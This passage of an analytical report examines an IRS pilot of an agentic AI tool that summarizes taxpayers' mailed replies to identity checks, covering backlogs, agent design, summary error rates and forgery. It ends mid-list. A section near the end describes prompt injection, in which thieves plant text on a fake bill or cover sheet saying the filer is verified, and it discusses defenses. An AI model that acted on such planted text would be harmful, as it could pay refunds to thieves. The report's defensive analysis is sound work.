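The agency's program for scanning paper returns is an example. In the 2026 season, outside vendors digitized 785,000 paper individual returns, 27.6% of the total, compared with less than 1% a year earlier. But the combined accuracy rate for scanned paper returns was 85%, down from 87% in 2025 and 92% in 2024. IRS employees who process paper by hand can fix some problems early, but the vendors can't, so another employee has to deal with those problems later. Paper returns waiting for processing fell by about 270,000, while suspended returns rose by 2 million. The Advocate suspects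 a connection, though identity-theft flags and other causes also add to the suspensions, and 785,000 scanned returns are far too few to explain the increase by themselves.

The equivalent risk for Clifford's tool is that a poor summary leads an employee to ask for a document the taxpayer has already sent. The employee would save a few minutes on the first reply, but someone would then have to handle a second one.

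The IRS's voicebots, automated systems that answer calls, completed only 17% of the calls they took in the 2026 season. Most of the other callers hung up or moved on to an employee. This is weak evidence about a tool that reads documents, which has the easier job in one respect because it doesn't need to keep a caller on the line. But counting the calls the voicebots took would have greatly overstated their usefulness, and a count of summaries produced would have the same flaw.

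The IRS also needs skilled staff to introduce such a tool, and in March GAO warned that the agency had pushed out many of the employees with that expertise, Government Executive (2026) reported. Before the filing season, a watchdog cautioned that initiatives to make up for lost staff might not produce results in time, Hussein reported for the Associated Press. Such warnings can be too pessimistic, since the season went better in most respects than the Advocate expected, and she gave technology much of the credit. However, she mainly praised the automated processing of ordinary returns, and potential fraud cases have dropped out of that processing.

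### When a case mostly waits

Handling time is a tiny part of a taxpayer's wait. At 1.21 cases an hour, an employee spends about 50 minutes on each case. That rate comes from a different kind of casework, but suppose a mailed reply to an identity check waits five weeks in the queue and then takes the same 50 minutes to handle. If the tool cut handling time to 52% of that for this case alone, the refund would arrive 24 minutes sooner.

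Most of the time saved on a reply would come from faster handling of the cases ahead of it in the queue, and this gain can be much bigger than the percentages in the table. For example, if a paper group closes 1,000 replies a week while 1,100 arrive, and 10,000 are already waiting, a new reply waits about ten weeks and the backlog grows by 100 a week. If handling time falls by 24%, to the cautious estimate of 76% of its current level, the group closes about 1,316 replies a week. The backlog then shrinks by 216 a week and is gone after 46 weeks, which removes nearly all of the ten-week wait. With handling time at 52%, the backlog would be gone in about 12 weeks.

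If 1,400 replies arrived each week instead, the group would still fall short under the same cautious estimate of the saving, and the backlog would keep growing, though more slowly. The backlog would shrink only if the tool raised the group's capacity above the rate at which replies arrive. The IRS partly controls that rate through its filters. Faster handling would make it easier to flag more returns, and if the agency widened its filters again, as it did for 2024, the new flags could use up the added capacity.

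Some of the wait happens outside the employee's queue. A letter takes days to arrive, the filer has to find last year's return, and the reply takes days to come back. If those steps take six weeks of an eight-week delay, removing the queue would save at most two weeks. Faster mail processing won't help a filer who keeps calling a line where the IRS answers 19% of calls, unless it moves the freed-up employees to the phones.

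A second queue could also form at the hand-off. Under the manual's procedure, the employee who opens a reply generally also resolves the account, so time saved on reading can be spent on deciding. But replies to the letter saying that the IRS could not authenticate someone go to a team lead for a determination. If the pilot created many more arrangements like this, with the tool preparing files for a few people to decide, the files could pile up awaiting a decision.

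### Where the saved time would go

Clifford's remarks suggest that employees would use the time saved for judgment, but the IRS has not publicly committed to that. In April the agency proposed cutting nearly 4,000 more jobs and using technology to make up the difference, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). According to the budget document, the IRS could not "sustain performance with a reduced headcount" without modernization. Under that plan, the time saved would let fewer people do the same work. The hiring drive came later, so the plan may have changed.

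In April testimony published by the IRS, Bisignano promised a "digital-first agency", and by October the goal was an "AI-first IRS" that would get more out of its workforce. That could mean more time for hard cases or more cases per person. In a memo to staff quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Bisignano also promised "a strong human touch wherever it is needed". This is a decent principle, but it doesn't specify who decides where that touch is needed.

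Even a successful tool might only restore the capacity the IRS recently lost. The IRS hasn't published staffing numbers for its paper groups, so these estimates rest on a guess that they shrank by the same 27% as the agency as a whole. With 73% of their former staff and handling time reduced to 52% of its former level, the groups could close about 40% more cases than before the cuts. With handling time at 76%, they would close about 4% fewer, and time spent checking summaries would reduce the number further.

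## What makes the tool agentic

The work the tool could save and the harm it could do both depend on what it can do without an employee. Clifford's description suggests that it has less freedom than the word "agentic" implies. His four steps come in a fixed order, and fairly ordinary software could follow them, using a language model to do the reading.

### The parts of an agent

An agentic tool has five parts:

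- a language model, which reads text and proposes what to do next
- access to other systems, such as scanned mail or taxpayer accounts
- a record of what the tool has done so far and what it found
- a loop, which goes back to the model after each step to pick the next one
- a rule for stopping

The model only generates text, so it can't open a taxpayer's account by itself. The software around it gives it the goal, a list of permitted actions and a record of the work so far. The model's output names an action, such as looking up the return the IRS received. The software performs the lookup, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. This continues until the model's output marks the job finished or the software reaches a limit, such as 30 steps.

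Without the record, the model could not see its earlier steps and might look up the same return repeatedly. The record is also the best evidence for anyone who later investigates what happened. Thornhill notes in Contestability that Clifford's account leaves open how the IRS would detect omissions. A full record could show that the tool never opened a page, but it would be less help if the tool opened the page and left its contents out of the summary.

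Under the AI policy that the IRS (2026) adopted in February, AI systems must have audit trails for all access to taxpayers' information, and the agency keeps logs of prompts (the text given to a model) for one year. That may be too short, since identity-theft victims' cases take more than a year on average.

The policy defines generative AI but not agentic AI. An agent still counts as AI because the policy's general definition, taken from a statute, includes "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning and acting. But the policy has no test that a tool must pass before an IRS office can call it agentic.

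### Software that isn't an agent

Suppose the IRS has put a nurse's return on hold and she answers its letter by mail. Her envelope contains eleven pages: the letter, a copy of this year's return, her wage statements, a photocopy of her driver's license and a handwritten note saying she changed banks in February. She forgot to include last year's return. Several kinds of software could help process her reply.

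| Software | What it would do with the nurse's reply | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule automation | Match the number on the IRS's letter and put the reply in the right queue | A rule that a programmer wrote |
| Fraud-scoring model | Score her return for its resemblance to identity theft | A cut-off that the IRS set |
| Chatbot | Answer an employee who asks whether she sent last year's return | The employee's next question |
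| One-step summarizer | Turn the eleven pages into a paragraph | Nothing, because the job is over |
| Agent | Find that last year's return is missing, then check whether she sent it with an earlier reply | The language model, within limits that people set |

Federal policy doesn't count a system as AI if it follows only rules people wrote. That exclusion covers robotic process automation, which typically repeats a set sequence of clicks and keystrokes. The IRS could therefore automate some of the clerical work, such as logging replies, without AI. It would have more trouble with the nurse's note, because programmers can't anticipate everything that people write by hand. However, a privacy questionnaire that the IRS (2025) completed for its lawyers' case-tracking system listed robotic process automation as a form of AI.

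The IRS's confidence threshold tool is harder to classify because it uses several models and leaves the result to a person, much as Clifford's tool would. But nothing in the published description suggests that its steps vary from one return to the next, so it probably isn't an agent. The difference is one of degree, since a tool that can search a dozen databases in any order is far more agentic than one that can only choose between summarizing a page and asking for a clearer scan.

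### One mailed reply, step by step

Bracken doesn't name any system the tool connects to, so this walk-through is reconstructed from Clifford's four steps and the manual's procedure for mailed replies. It assumes the tool can read IRS records but can't change them.

To review the response, the tool would read scans of the nurse's eleven pages. It would label each page in its own working file and change nothing else. Even at this stage, it would have to choose which of the manual's procedures applies. If it mistook a faint fax for a blank reply and nobody checked the original, the response would be lost at the first step.

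The tool would summarize the reply using the same pages and its own labels, and add a paragraph to the file. It would have to choose what to leave out before knowing what is in dispute. The note about the bank may look trivial, because the tool hasn't yet compared the nurse's bank details with anything. An agent could revise the summary later, whereas software that runs each step once could not.

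To build a case, the tool would read the return the IRS received, and perhaps wage records and earlier returns. Say the nurse's address and refund amount match but the bank account doesn't. A thief may have broken into her account and changed the return, or she may have mailed a printout from before she switched banks. The tool would have to choose whether to report the mismatch or look further first, for example at the account she used last year, but either way it would change only the case file.

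The manual asks filers for last year's return, presumably because a thief is less likely to have it. A tool with the goal of completing the file could fetch the IRS's own copy instead, which would make the file look complete and hide the fact that the nurse never produced the return.

To hand off the case, the tool would check its own record, decide when to act, and change the file's status so that it enters an employee's queue. If it did this too early, the employee would have to finish the work. Waiting too long would be worse, because a file that never seemed ready could sit without any employee knowing about it. A deadline would prevent that by sending the file to an employee after, say, two days, whatever state it was in.

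The employee would then decide whether the nurse had proved her identity without last year's return. If she had, the IRS would settle the bank problem by mailing her a check.

### Whether the job needs an agent

Most replies to identity checks probably don't need an agent, because the manual lists the documents to look for, the details to compare and what to do about each result. A fixed workflow, in which people choose the order of the steps in advance, could use a language model to label the pages and write the summary, ordinary code to compare the refund amounts, and a checklist to determine when the file is ready.

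A fixed workflow would also be easier to test because it has only one or a few possible sequences of actions. An agent that can choose among five actions at each of six steps has 5⁶, or 15,625, so testers could only sample its behavior. Repeating a test might not produce the same behavior either, since the IRS cautions employees in its policy that a language model may respond differently to the same prompt.

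Errors can also accumulate. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless file after *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. If *p* were 98%, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance would be 92% after four steps and 78% after twelve. The calculation understates an agent's accuracy if some of the extra steps are checks that catch earlier mistakes. For example, an agent that went back to the nurse's note after finding the bank mismatch would have improved the file with that extra step.

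The better argument for an agent is that replies vary. People send half a document, answer a different letter, or enclose a note that changes the meaning of the rest. A programmer can add a branch for each case, but the branches multiply, and someone has to revise them whenever the IRS amends its manual. A fixed workflow would have much more trouble with audits by mail, because the papers are less standard. Clifford wants to extend the tool to other areas, which may be why he wants an agent now. For identity checks alone, the IRS could use a fixed workflow and send anything that doesn't fit straight to an employee.

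### What more power would change

Clifford did not describe the tool as able to write to taxpayers or alter their accounts. Either power would change the risk, partly because some of the mail comes from thieves. A thief could attempt what security researchers call prompt injection by printing an instruction at the bottom of a fake utility bill to treat the filer's identity as verified. This sometimes works because the model receives both the document and the IRS's own instructions as text. If the tool can only write a case file, a successful injection produces a slanted file that an employee may catch, whereas a tool that can release refunds would pay the thief.

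Letting a tool request missing documents may help honest filers more than anything Clifford described. If the nurse's reply waits five weeks before an employee notices that last year's return is missing, a tool that read the reply and asked for the return on the first day could save her most of that time. But a mistaken request would waste her time and create another reply for someone to process. A standard letter with a fixed list of documents would limit the possible mistakes.

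Letters written by the tool itself would be riskier, because they could include an invented deadline or promise a refund. A letter that explained exactly why a document had failed would also help a forger make a better one next time. IRS policy forbids employees from using generative AI for messages to taxpayers "without appropriate validation", so an employee would presumably have to check such letters.

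Changing an account is the most serious of these powers. The IRS may never recover a wrongly released refund. Wrongly marking the nurse's return as identity theft would take it out of processing, and she would have to get the IRS to undo the mistake. The policy bars generative AI from making binding determinations on taxpayers' rights "without proper oversight". This still allows a supervised agent to alter accounts, so Clifford's promise about human judgment goes further than the policy.

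How the IRS enforces a limit also matters. Telling the model not to release refunds is fairly weak protection, because models don't always follow instructions. Giving it a login without permission to release them is much stronger, because nothing the model writes can get around a missing permission.

Broader access to data, even read-only, would also change the risk. Clifford told the panel that AI and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, would let agencies share information safely. If the law allowed it, a tool with access to other agencies' records might resolve more mismatches without a letter to the filer, but it would also bring those agencies' mistakes into the case file.

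### The IRS's other agents

According to Axios, the IRS first used AI agents when it began rolling out Salesforce's Agentforce in November 2025. A one-step summarizer and a search engine could handle the case summaries and searches planned for Agentforce, so the word "agent" in a product's name is weak evidence that the software chooses its own steps. Clifford's use of "agentic" is likewise weak evidence that the pilot tool does so.

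The IRS can enforce the limit on payments that Salesforce's executive described by giving the agents no access to payment systems. The limit on final decisions is harder to enforce, because an employee who relies on an agent's summary may in effect leave the decision to the agent. The executive described both limits at launch, so they reflect the intended design, not how the agents have behaved.

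Privacy assessments from June 2025 give some idea of what agents on these platforms could reach. The Chief Counsel system receives data from court dockets and from the Integrated Data Retrieval System, where employees look up taxpayers' accounts, but it isn't listed as sending anything back. An agent there probably couldn't change a taxpayer's account through those connections. The IRS (2025) assessment of the Taxpayer Advocate's system lists its connection to the same account system as outgoing. This may only mean that the Advocate's system sends requests for information, since the assessment describes retrieving case details. If it can also send changes, an agent with an employee's permissions might be able to make them.

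In both assessments, the answer to the question about AI is "No", which is unsurprising five months before the rollout. But a file list on the IRS website dates both documents to 1 May 2026, almost six months after the rollout. The Chief Counsel system had gone through a new assessment just to add a one-way feed of court records, so adding an AI agent would probably require another. Perhaps the agents weren't running yet, or the IRS hadn't published the newer assessments. The date is weak evidence, because other files on the list have the same date, which may come from a bulk upload. Neither the IRS nor Salesforce appears to have published results by late 2026, such as how much faster cases closed.

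The Treasury inventory lists the other two known agents. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a review from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, says the inventory came out in January 2026. The inventory put both tools at the "pre-deployment" stage. Under IRS policy, a project enters that stage once it has a documented purpose and the resources to begin, so there may have been no working software at the time. There seems to be no later public news of either tool. There may also be more agents, since GAO found that about half of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects.

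The mail-routing tool would handle taxpayers' letters after scanning, so it could feed them directly to Clifford's tool. FedScoop quotes two possible uses from the inventory. The AI could choose a destination for each letter as it arrives, or generate "routing logic dictionaries", presumably lists of rules for other software to apply. Employees could check and correct such a list before it was used, which they can't do with choices that an agent makes letter by letter. Clifford's office could similarly have a model draft the rules for sorting replies, then run them as a fixed workflow. It's unclear whether that workflow would count as AI, since the federal exclusion is for rules that humans define.

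The cloud-infrastructure tool is the closer parallel to building a case. It uses several AI "personas", such as an architect and a security specialist, to look for security problems in the code. It may make "bounded decisions", and it writes up its findings for employees to review. An engineer can check a finding by testing the line of code, but an employee who suspects that the summary of the nurse's reply left something out would have to read the eleven pages.

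## Whether reading and summarizing a taxpayer's reply is rote work

Clifford's word "rote" fits sorting a taxpayer's pages much better than it fits summarizing the taxpayer's explanation or building a case. Those two tasks take judgment about what to include, and studies of model-written summaries find that the most common error is leaving something out.

### What makes a task rote

A task is rote if the same input always calls for the same action, so if two competent clerks handle the same envelope differently, one of them has made a mistake. When a task requires someone to decide what matters, it takes judgment, and two competent clerks can disagree without either being wrong.

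Reading a smudged date on a lease can be hard, but it is still rote work because the date has one right answer, which anyone with a better scan can check. A letter has no single correct summary, even if it is neatly typed and easy to summarize. The IRS could therefore score the tool's dates against an answer key, but it would have to decide what a good summary contains before it could score the summaries.

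The table adds two tasks that Clifford didn't name, extracting dates and spotting missing documents, because both are presumably part of reading the pages.

| Task | Is it rote? | Where judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pages in order | Yes | Almost nowhere |
| Extracting a date | Yes | Choosing among dates, if a lease has one for signing and one for moving in |
| Spotting a missing document | Mostly, if there is a list | Deciding whether a pay stub can replace a wage statement |
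| Summarizing an explanation | No | Choosing what to keep and how to word it |
| Building a case | No | Deciding which facts bear on the question and which conflicts between them matter |

Careful readers can differ a lot on what matters. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), legal experts and a model each listed the issues in a set of court judgments. The model found 76% of one expert's issues but only 60% of another's, so the two experts' lists must have differed, even though both had the same written guidelines.

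A more detailed rule can bring judgment closer to rote work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models grade how serious it would be to lose particular details from a medical note. Agreement was barely above chance without a written rubric (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and was 0.66 with one. The two tests also used different models and details, so the rubric may not explain all of this large gap.

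The IRS manual lists the documents to look for in a reply, a bit like a rubric. The person who writes that list also uses judgment, deciding once for all taxpayers, and some taxpayers will send documents that the writer didn't foresee.

### The clerical view and the objection to it

There is a good argument that all of this is clerical. Paralegals index the exhibits in a lawsuit, and nobody thinks they decide the case. A summary can't release a refund, and an employee who doubts it can check the original pages, provided the IRS passes them on. An identity check also concerns a narrower question than a lawsuit, so summarizing the reply involves less selection. Even an employee who reads eleven pages before deciding relies on their memory of them, which is also a kind of summary.

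The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, tried a similar division of labor in 2024. Its tool summarized asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and caseworkers made the decisions. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. A quality check on a sample of decisions found no real difference between the groups.

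This supports the clerical view less than it seems to. Before caseworkers saw the summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes apparently don't include the specialists' time. Some caseworkers also said they saved little time, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office now uses the tool in casework and that it runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In an earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said the ministry had not yet rolled it out.

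The objection is that summarizing means selecting facts, and whoever selects the facts shapes the decision. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, argues that summarizing asylum cases "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection". A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law site, warns that the summaries may "filter out" crucial information and notes that asylum seekers don't get to see them. Thornhill makes much the same point about the IRS in *Contestability*, writing that "an employee who decides on a file is deciding on that file."

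The comparison with paralegals helps the objectors. An index is harmless mainly because it lists everything. A paralegal who chose which five exhibits the judge read would have a lot of power over the case, and summarizing is closer to that than to indexing.

A summary's wording can also affect how believable a taxpayer sounds. "She says she moved in March" sounds more doubtful than "she moved in March", though both could come from the same letter. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize news interviews and product reviews, and about 22% of the summaries differed in tone from the original. Most of the changes were mild, such as from negative to neutral, and the models were small or old even then. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models on news stories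 and found that their summaries often slanted events more than human-written ones did. Neither experiment measured whether the change in tone affected anyone's decision.

The objection seems right about explanations, because the tool can't shorten a taxpayer's story without choosing what to leave out. It seems much weaker about enclosed documents, since the tool could list every page without selecting anything.

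### Four difficult replies

In Thornhill's example, the tool summarizes the filer's lease, utility bill and employer's letter as "address documents provided". This is accurate, and it would be sufficient if the only question were whether she sent proof of address. But the IRS wants to know whether she is the person who earned the wages on the return. The employer's letter may be the most useful document for that, because it connects her to a company whose wage statement the agency may already have, but the summary doesn't distinguish it from the utility bill.

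The tool could easily prevent this mistake by listing each document by type and issuer, with a link to the page. Making this list is close to rote, and for three documents it would take the employee a few seconds longer to read.

Now suppose her letter is handwritten. Reading it is rote in principle, since the tool either gets her words right or doesn't. But say she wrote "my brother does my taxes", crossed it out and wrote "I do my own taxes" above it. A typed version has to either include the crossed-out line or omit it. Most readers would omit it, but an employee checking who filed the return might want to see it.

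A reply in Spanish is also harder because an employee who doesn't read Spanish depends on the tool for both the translation and the choice of what to report. A filer might write "la declaración la mandó mi primo", meaning "my cousin sent the return". If the tool summarized this as "filer states that someone else sent the return", the translation would be fine, but the employee might follow the procedure for identity theft when the filer may only have meant that her cousin helped her file online. The same confusion could arise in English, but any employee could resolve it by reading the letter.

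In the last example, the return reports $9,400 in withholding, but the wage statement in the envelope shows $3,900. Noticing the difference is rote, but explaining it isn't, because the filer may have forgotten to enclose the statement from a second job, a dishonest preparer may have inflated the refund without telling her, or she may have made up the number herself.

It isn't clear that the mismatch belongs in the file, because an identity check is meant to establish who filed the return, and checking income and withholding is a separate step. Leaving the mismatch out could hide a sign of fraud, but putting it in the first line could turn the employee against someone who had just proved who she was. The manual's list of documents doesn't settle this, so the tool's designers will have to decide.

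### Four kinds of error

An omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out, such as the employer's letter. An invention is a statement with no basis in the documents, such as that the woman enclosed a driver's license when she didn't. A misattribution attaches a real fact to the wrong person or document, such as giving the landlord's address as hers. A misread scan is an error in reading the text on a page, such as reading apartment 17 as apartment 11.

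A summary can get a fact right but invent the reason for it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated patient records, one summary had a doctor raising the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". The doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the first dose, and the new blood test hadn't been done. A tool that summarizes taxpayers' explanations could likewise invent a filer's reasons for moving or changing banks, and the sentence would look reasonable.

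A model can misread a scanned reply before it starts summarizing. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested nine models on 49 real maternity forms that busy South African clinic staff had filled in by hand. The best models got about 85% of the fields exactly right, counting blank fields they correctly left blank. Without those, the best score was 78%. On free text, the best model's error rate was 0.50, or one added, missing or wrong word for every two words in the text. When the models couldn't read a field, they left it blank, guessed or made something up instead of flagging it.

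These forms are full of medical shorthand, and taxpayers have more reason to write legibly to the IRS. Even so, unmarked guesses at unclear words are a serious problem, because the employee can't tell which words to check.

Misreading usually has mundane causes. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces errors on scanned psychological tests to misread numbers, upside-down pages, messy handwriting and values taken from the wrong row. Misread numbers accounted for 90 of 260 errors on one group of tests. Dates can also be hard to extract. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), five commercial systems extracting details from checks scored between 0.87 and 0.99 out of 1 on the amount, but only between 0.47 and 0.80 on the date. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found nearly every real date but reported 686 wrong dates along with 304 right ones. Extracting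 a date from a check is rote work by the definition above, yet these systems did it poorly.

### How models compare with people

Medicine has the best comparisons, because hospitals have both the records and the doctors who summarize them. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, use the notes on 256 poisoning patients at a Chinese hospital to write the record of the senior physician's first ward round. Three experienced emergency physicians then graded these records and the real ones without knowing the source of each.

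| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies, including misattributions | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Inventions | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models' records contained invented information about as often as the physicians' did. Omissions account for about four fifths of the difference in total errors. Some of the physicians' mistakes were also serious, such as copying fluid around the lungs as fluid around the heart, or recording a drug the patient never got. Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse were rare, but appeared in eight of DeepSeek's records, five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians'.

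The graders gave DeepSeek's records a slightly higher overall score than the physicians' records, although DeepSeek's had almost twice as many errors. Fluent, well-organized text can evidently score well despite omissions, so the IRS would learn little about accuracy by asking employees whether they like the summaries.

The task in this study was wider than Clifford's, since the records also covered diagnosis and treatment. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is a closer match, and the results were similar. Twenty-two physicians compared summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco and found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's and 1.82 in the physicians'. Overall quality was about the same. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, pairs of clinicians reviewed summaries for 292 patients at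 a Dutch hospital. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The model's summaries were about as correct but less complete.

In the test on simulated patient records, raters preferred the AI's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, sometimes because the clinician had left out something important. There seems to be no published error rate for IRS employees who read mailed replies, and without one nobody can say whether the tool would make more mistakes than they do.

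Legal files are longer and messier than most hospital notes. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits, each with many documents, and checked the results against legal experts' summaries. All the models were good at simple items like the filing date and poor at rarer ones like settlements. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the checklist facts in the experts' summaries. Results generally got worse as the files got longer. This favors the IRS, because even the shortest of these lawsuits is far longer than a typical reply to an identity check. Going through the documents in pieces and filling in a checklist raised the share of facts found by 28 percentage points on average, compared with the top models' summaries. A fixed workflow would handle a taxpayer's reply the same way.

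The best evidence on "build a case" comes from environmental law. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, turned real pollution cases, with their inspection records, photographs and interviews, into 2,521 test items. Another language model graded the open-ended answers. These are the scores, out of 100, for the five best models:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Range across the five models |
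|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from several pieces of evidence | 97.3 | 66.5–97.3 |
| Naming the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
| Combining the evidence | 23.6 | 23.6–49.5 |
| Finding contradictions | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the five at extracting facts and the worst at combining them. A model may therefore read every page correctly and still build a poor case, which a test of reading alone wouldn't reveal.

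The scores also fit poorly with Clifford's plan for the tool to build the case and a person to decide. These models were much better at naming the penalty, which sounds like the decision, than at putting the evidence together, which sounds like the preparation. The penalty task is easier because it starts from established facts and a clear rule. The same is true of the decision in many identity checks, which is nearly automatic once someone has worked out what the papers show, so most of the judgment may lie in the part that Clifford called rote.

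The models in these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but omissions have been a persistent problem. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program of the same name that searches for missing facts. Two clinicians reviewed its findings on 25 model-written hospital summaries and agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. Any short summary has to leave things out, and such a program will find gaps that an ordinary reader would forgive, but the clinicians judged that these omissions mattered.

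One safeguard is to have a second model compare the summary with the original pages. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI, tested eight versions of this check on medical notes. When a flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the checking models scored it below a correct note 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A missing fact leaves the checking model no sentence to compare with the source.

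Listing the facts in the source first and then looking for each one in the note worked better. The two methods that did this caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 3% and 6% of the good ones. Both still missed most omissions, but this approach might do better on identity checks, because the IRS already knows which documents it is looking for.

### When the sender may be a thief

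Error rates from hospitals are a poor guide to how often the tool will misread taxpayers' replies, because they are averages over ordinary documents. Patients' records may be wrong, but hardly anyone forges them to fool the software that summarizes them. Some of the people who answer the IRS's letters are criminals trying to get a refund, and a thief who learned which kinds of pages the tool misreads could send those on purpose.

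Forgery is an old problem, but *DocShield* (2026) describes how generative AI has made it easier to alter receipts, contracts and official notices convincingly. A language model can look for signs of tampering, but when the signs are faint, it often gives a plausible explanation with no basis in the image. An employee who read "fonts are consistent with a genuine statement" could not tell whether the model had actually checked the fonts.

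An accurate summary can also help a forger. If a fake wage statement shows $48,000, a tool that writes "wage statement shows $48,000" is accurate, but the employee no longer sees the crooked box or odd typeface that might have raised suspicion, and the number looks the same as one from a real employer. Listing documents by type would have helped Thornhill's filer, but here the entry would just be "wage statement", so the employee still needs to see the image.

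The strongest defense against a forged document is to compare it with records the sender doesn't control, as IRS employees already do with wage records and commercial databases. The quality of the forgery then hardly matters. The comparison fails when the employer's statement hasn't arrived yet, or when a thief sends the taxpayer's genuine records.

Simple consistency checks help too. On a US wage statement, for example, the Social Security tax should be 6.2% of the wages subject to it, so $48,000 in such wages should come with $2,976 in tax. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model write such checks as ordinary code, which experts inspect before employees rely on it. The code then checks individual cases, so the model's unpredictability doesn't affect them. An arithmetic check like this one catches careless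 forgers but not those who know the 6.2% rule.

Finding contradictions between documents would catch more forgeries, since it is hard to keep fake documents consistent with each other, but it was the models' weakest skill in the pollution cases. People aren't especially good at it either. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that readers struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the conflicting passages are far apart.

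The newer problem is prompt injection, or text planted to steer the model. The text doesn't have to be a command. A fake cover sheet stating that an IRS office has already confirmed the filer's identity could mislead the model, and it might mislead a hurried employee as well. Uploaded files carry an extra risk because they can contain text that software reads but a person can't see.

Developers commonly mark the document's text as material to analyze, train models to ignore instructions inside it, and screen incoming pages for suspicious wording. The IRS could also convert uploads to plain images, which would remove hidden text but leave anything printed on the page. These measures make attacks fail more often, but none is reliable enough to depend on alone. Thieves can also keep trying. If a screen stopped 99% of such letters and they sent 1,000, about ten would get through.

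Stricter screening would hurt honest filers. Someone who has waited since February might well write "please mark my identity as verified", which is almost exactly the wording a filter would look for. A sensible design would send that letter to an employee to read in full and wouldn't count it as evidence of fraud.

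## What it takes for an employee to make the decision

Clifford's promise that judgment will stay with people protects taxpayers only if the employee checks the tool's work against what the taxpayer sent. This checking is hard to do well. In one experiment, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught at most about a third of the mistakes, and Michigan's unemployment agency had to reverse thousands of fraud findings that its own investigators had worked on.

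### Signing, overruling and weighing

"A human decides" can mean that someone signs off on the result, could overrule the tool, or has weighed the evidence. For example, the nurse who mailed eleven pages forgot last year's return and enclosed a note about changing banks. The tool's summary might read "prior-year return missing, bank details do not match" and leave out the note.

An employee who reads that line, clicks to keep the hold and opens the next file has signed off on the hold. The IRS could truthfully tell the nurse that a person decided her case, and the record would show the employee's name and the time of the decision.

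Employees have the power to overrule the tool if the software and the office's rules let them release a return it has flagged, even if they go years without doing so. We can't learn much from counting how often they overrule it, since a very low count could mean either that the tool is good or that employees aren't checking its work.

To weigh the evidence, an employee has to read what the nurse sent, ask what it proves, and let the answer affect the decision. An employee who did this would find the note, see that it explains the bank mismatch, and have only the missing return left to consider. The IRS could test for this by adding files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many of the mistakes employees catch.

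Clifford said that the tool would hand over a file when it's "really ready" for a decision, which suggests that the evidence has been gathered by then. An employee who went back to the pages would be reopening work that was meant to be finished, even though "making judgments", the phrase that Bracken quotes, sounds like weighing the evidence.

Overruling this tool is also an odd idea because, as Clifford describes it, the tool doesn't recommend anything. The employee would have to disagree with its description of the evidence, which is hard without seeing the evidence.

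### What weighing the evidence requires

The employee needs the original pages. Employees would probably use scans that open next to the summary much more than scans in a separate system.

Employees also need time to read, but most of the time the tool could save is time they now spend reading. An employee who reads all eleven of the nurse's pages saves little time except on the sorting and the write-up. If managers base their targets on how fast people can work from summaries alone, the employees who read the pages will miss those targets.

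Training has to cover the tool's typical mistakes as well as the taxpayer's documents. Employees need to know that summaries tend to leave things out, so that they look for what is missing. If they expect invented facts instead, they will check only the sentences that are there. In the longer term, new employees who mostly see summaries may never learn what a genuine wage statement looks like, because people learn that by handling thousands of them.

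Authority to disagree means an employee can correct the file and release the return without needing more approvals than they would to accept the file. Doing so must also not leave the employee worse off. At present the risks are probably lopsided. If an employee releases a thief's refund, the IRS loses money and can trace the loss to that employee, but if the employee wrongly keeps the hold on the nurse's return, she waits longer and nobody may ever trace the delay. The agency could even this out by checking a sample of continued holds and counting the wrong ones as errors.

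### Whether a human decision protects taxpayers

The argument that it does has four premises:

- Some of the tool's files will leave out or misstate something important.
- Employees will notice many of these mistakes.
- They will correct the ones they notice.
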